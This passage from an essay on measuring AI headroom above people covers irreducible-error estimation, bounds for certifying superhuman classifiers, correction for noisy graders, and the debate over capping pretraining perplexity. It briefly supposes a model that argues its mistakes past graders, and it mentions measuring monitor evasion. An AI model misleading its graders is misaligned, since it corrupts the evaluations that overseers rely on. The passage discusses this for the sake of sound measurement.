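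To estimate the irreducible error, Fudenberg and colleagues used a method they call table lookup. It groups past cases with identical inputs and predicts each group's average for new cases. The method needs many records for every combination of inputs. If a group has m records, the squared error of its average on new cases is 1 + 1/m times the irreducible error, which makes people look closer to the limit than they are.

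In the clinic described earlier, the Brier floor without the blood test is 0.165, and a rule that gives every patient a 75% chance of illness scores 0.1875. A doctor who scores 0.18 is therefore 33% complete. With only ten past patients of each kind, table lookup would put the floor at about 0.1815, and the same doctor would appear to be 125% complete. With 1,000 of each kind, the error in the floor would be negligible. Where inputs rarely repeat, the researcher needs one of the Bayes error estimators that use soft labels or similar cases instead of table lookup.

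Completeness also depends on the mix of cases and on the baseline. On ForecastBench, superforecasters have an adjusted Brier score of about 0.097, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50%. With 0.25 as the baseline, their completeness would be 96% if the irreducible error were 0.09 and 77% if it were 0.05. With ordinary people's score of 0.138 as the baseline, it would be 85% or 47%. A researcher should therefore also report the headroom, the gap between the superforecasters' score and the irreducible error, which is 0.007 or 0.047 whatever the baseline. Nobody knows which is nearer the truth, so in forecasting, researchers have to rely mostly on searching for a better judge.

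### Four ways to look for a better judge

The easiest test is to compare individuals with teams. For interchangeable judges, the expected squared error of an average of k forecasts has the form A + B/k, where B is the part that averaging removes. The expected error of an unlimited team is therefore twice the pairs' error minus the individuals' error. If individuals have an error of 0.200 and pairs 0.185, an unlimited team would have an error of 0.170, so there is room to improve on individuals by at least 0.03.

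If teams do no better, the judges may be near the limit, but they may also have copied one another or made the same mistakes. The score of a huge team does not show where the limit is either, because averaging estimates does not combine what people know. Suppose two people start from even odds, and each finds an independent clue that raises the probability to 80%. Their average is still 80%, but someone who knew both clues would say 94%.

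A second test is whether more skill, time or computing still lowers the error. If the most skilled judges are clearly ahead of the next best, the next best have room to improve. An error that stays about the same over a wide range of effort suggests a limit. The information has to stay the same throughout, because a forecaster who spends a week on a question also sees a week of extra news, which can lower the error even if the extra effort does not.

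A flat error curve can start to fall again, so a plateau may not be a limit. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in how well they had learned to predict text in the first stage of training. Within months, the next models improved rapidly.

The third test adds new inputs to see how long a verdict will last. If the error falls, as it did when Dutch researchers asked people about their plans for children, the verdict will not hold for an AI system that can collect such information. If the error does not fall, the new inputs may be worthless, or there may be too few cases to learn how to use them. Replacing the new inputs with the same number of columns of random figures can help tell which. If the random figures raise a model's error and the real inputs do not, the real inputs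 contain something useful.

The last test is whether strong models built in different ways reach similar scores. Similar scores alone are weak evidence, because they can come from shared training data, copied market prices or a faulty answer key. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models, have stopped rising at about 93%. The newsletter Understanding AI explains that around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a much higher score is impossible without cheating. This limit comes from the exam, not from the subjects it covers. A researcher can check for faulty answers by reading a sample of the questions on which the models agree with one another but not with the key. Similar scores are better evidence if the models also agree case by case.

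A domain can pass several of these tests and still have ample room above people. If eye doctors in 2016 had tried to tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph, working in teams or taking extra time would probably not have helped, although the photograph contained the signal. Passing the tests is therefore convincing only alongside a known source of chance or a direct estimate of the irreducible error.

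### Scoring a model that may beat its graders

All of these tests need correct answers, and in many fields the only available answers are human judgments. If experts write the answer key, a better model loses points wherever the experts are wrong. Manheim, in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, warns that for many tasks we might therefore not notice when AI becomes far better than the best people.

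Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, found a way to compare a model with its annotators without knowing any of the right answers. It uses two bounds:

- The annotators' average accuracy is at most the square root of the average rate at which they agree with one another.
- The model's accuracy is at least the rate at which it agrees with the annotators' combined label, such as a majority vote.

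If the second number is higher than the first, the model is better than the average annotator.

The first bound holds because two annotators who are both right must agree. If each is right with probability a, and one being right does not make the other less likely to be right, they agree at least a² of the time, so a is at most the square root of their agreement rate. The judges in the earlier example are each right 80% of the time and agree on 68% of items. The square root of 0.68 is about 0.825, so the bound is only 2.5 points too high. A perfect model would agree with a majority vote of three such judges on 89.6% of items and would pass easily.

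A model that is right 85% of the time would fail, although it is better than the judges, because it would agree with the majority on only 77.7% of items. It would need an accuracy of about 91% to pass. The strictly proven version of the first bound also counts each annotator's perfect agreement with themselves. With three annotators, this raises the bound to 88.7% and the accuracy the model needs to 98.9%. Both bounds also need a margin for chance, which for the model's bound is almost four points with 1,000 items and 95% confidence.

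So far the method errs on the side of caution, but it can err in the other direction if its second assumption fails. The assumption is that, on items where the combined label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the right label as any particular wrong one. With two classes, this means the model must be right at least half of the time when the majority is wrong. That condition is hard to meet for a model that learned from people's labels.

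Suppose 30% of items are trick questions that each annotator answers correctly 40% of the time, and annotators get 90% of the rest right. Their average accuracy is 75%, they agree on 73% of items, and the first bound is 85%. A model that perfectly imitates the majority of a large panel agrees with it on every item, so it passes with an apparent accuracy of 100%. But it gets every trick question wrong, so its true accuracy is only 70%, below the average annotator's 75%.

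Xu and colleagues confirmed the bounds in artificial experiments where they knew the right answers. They then applied the method to published results on two language tasks, judging the sentiment of a text and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Under their assumptions, several models were very probably better than the average annotator, though this doesn't show that they were better than experts or teams. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023) argues that serious flaws in the standard language benchmarks distort comparisons between people and models.

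Some people can rule answers out even if nobody can pick the right one. A cardiologist may be sure that an illness is not a heart disease without knowing what it is. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use such judgments to score a model on questions with K options, each of which has its own specialist. For each question, they pick a specialist at random and ask whether that specialist's option is correct. When the answer is no, they record whether the model avoided the rejected option. If it did so in a share q of these cases, then

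estimated accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

With four options, a model that avoids the rejected option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. The estimate is below 90% because a model can avoid the rejected option and still choose another wrong one. A rejection carries less information than a right answer, so the method needs more of them, by a factor of 1 + (K − 2)/accuracy, where K is the number of options. For a model that is 95% accurate, this means about three times as many with four options and nine times as many with ten.

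The estimates were accurate without a full answer key in tests on popular benchmarks and on finance and medical questions divided among specialists. Yin and colleagues also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance.

But the method assumes that specialists never reject a right answer, and the formula magnifies their mistakes. If 2% of the rejections on four-option questions were wrong, regardless of how the model answered, a model with 95% accuracy would appear to be only 89% accurate. Specialists also have to divide the possible answers among themselves, so the method suits diagnosis better than company strategy.

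### Correcting for noisy graders

When graders mark answers right or wrong, a researcher who knows how often they err can correct the score. Suppose they accept 85% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. A model that is 95% accurate then gets a score of

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.8175

or about 82%. Even a perfect model would score only 85%, so a series of improving models would level off there and seem to have reached a limit. To recover the true accuracy, subtract the rate at which graders accept wrong answers from the score, and divide by the difference between their two acceptance rates:

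accuracy = (0.8175 − 0.20) / (0.85 − 0.20) = 0.95

The correction is sensitive to errors in those rates. If the researcher believed the graders accepted 82% of right answers instead of 85%, the result would be 99.6%.

Measuring a grader's error rates requires answers already known to be right or wrong, and it is often better to use those answers to score the model directly. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches for AI graders. Each of eight models graded the other seven on a multiple-choice exam, which made 56 pairs. Measuring the grader's error rates would have taken fewer human labels than checking a random sample of answers in only six pairs, and in none on a second exam that included pictures. Claude Sonnet 5 graded 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, yet measuring its error rates would have taken four times as many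 labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly.

The problem gets worse as models improve. A grader who accepts nearly every answer looks accurate when nearly every answer is right, even if they can hardly tell right answers from wrong ones. By Choi and colleagues' formula, measuring the graders in the example above would take more than six times as many reliable labels as checking the 95% accurate model itself.

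Graders' error rates can also change with the model. Suppose researchers found that graders accept 20% of ordinary mistakes, but a new model defends its mistakes so well that the graders accept 60% of them. If the model is right 80% of the time, it scores 80%, but correcting that score with the old 20% rate raises it to 92%. Researchers therefore need to measure the graders' error rates again on each new model's mistakes, which are the hardest to find if the model is better than the people looking for them.

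Researchers don't need graders when a program or a real-world outcome can show whether an answer is correct. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. This works well in mathematics, where a proof checker can confirm a solution. Solving such a problem shows that there was room above people, but failing to solve it doesn't show whether there is a limit.

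### Text prediction as a yardstick

Text prediction can be scored without human graders, because each prediction can be checked against the actual next word. In late 2026, AI developers began to discuss using it to decide how capable AI should become. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on developers to agree on limits, with safeguards in place before each step up in capability. The suggested measure is perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's chief scientist had proposed a week earlier.

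Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate a model's loss. The model reads the start of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, or log-perplexity, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the token that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the perplexity in this example is 2.

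The loss has a floor for the same reason as the Brier score. Where a text could continue in several ways, even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability among them. The floor is the entropy of the text:

loss = entropy of the text + excess loss

If one token follows 90% of the time and another 10%, the entropy is 0.325 nats. A model that assigns them probabilities of 70% and 30% has a loss of 0.441, and only the excess of 0.116 is avoidable.

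Nobody knows the entropy of real text. In 1951 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a text letter by letter until they were right, and used the number of guesses to bound its entropy. Such bounds partly reflect how well people guess. Researchers now also fit a curve to the losses of increasingly large models and estimate the entropy from where the curve levels off. One fit, for DeepMind's Chinchilla models, levels off at a loss of 1.69, but this is an extrapolation and applies only to that kind of text and that way of splitting it into tokens.

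People are far from this floor. Even GPT-2 small, an early model that writes much worse than a person, predicts the next token better than people do. AI led people in perplexity long before it could do most human work, so a limit on how far AI may exceed people can't simply be a limit on that lead.

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, instead uses the measure to compare models. He publishes the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and argues that developers should base shared safety standards on such figures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

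These figures cannot show how much room is left. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) notes that Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the proposal's problems. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove half of the excess loss if the floor for the code were 0.7, but only a sixth if it were 0.3.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's losses in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it measures only the first stage of training. It leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models:

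| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

Of the four models, GPT-4.5 was the best at predicting text, but o3 was clearly more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their capability scores were 130, 133 and 140.

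Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, measured the same effect in 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. Ivanov is uncertain whether leading companies' models behave the same way, but if they do, a cap on perplexity could slow progress by about half at most.

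Part of the reason may be that an average over all tokens gives little weight to the few that matter most. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the decisive step in an argument. A model that raises its probability for these tokens from 10% to 90% has become far better at such arguments, but its average loss falls by only about 0.002 nats per token.

Kaplan's other two objections concern using loss as a limit. Developers could change the loss by adjusting the training or the test format, and a cap would push them towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues illustrate the first problem with an extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z, which could be extremely capable yet have infinite perplexity. They still favour a cap as part of a wider set of limits. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well a model can evade monitoring and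 how much AI speeds up AI research.

Each domain needs its own tests of how far AI can surpass people, because a precise score on one task does not carry over to others. Text prediction has exact scoring, unlimited data and a floor on error that certainly exists, but it still reveals little about AI's headroom above people in strategy or persuasion.

### Eight domains compared

The table applies these standards to domains discussed so far. "Room above people" means how much a judge or system could outperform trained people who have simple tools and the same information. For grades and weather, those tools include ordinary statistical and physical models. Entries with a question mark are judgments that new evidence could easily change.

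| Domain | Room above people | Ease of checking one answer | Strength of the evidence about room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal mathematical proof | Large | Easy with a proof checker | Strong |
| Predicting the next token | Large | Easy, since the text gives the answer | Strong |
| Changing opinions in text chat | Large at machine speed, small at human speed (?) | Hard, because it takes an experiment with many listeners | Strong for speed, weak for the ceiling |
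| Diagnosis from medical images | Moderate, varying by disease (?) | Moderate, if later tests settle the diagnosis | Moderate |
| Elections and other events within months | Small to moderate (?) | Hard, since one result shows little | Weak |
| Teenagers' grades, six years ahead | Small (?) | Easy to score after six years, but one result shows little | Moderate |
| Detailed weather after two weeks | Small | Easy to score two weeks later | Moderate to strong |
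| Company strategy over ten years | Unknown | Very hard | Very weak |
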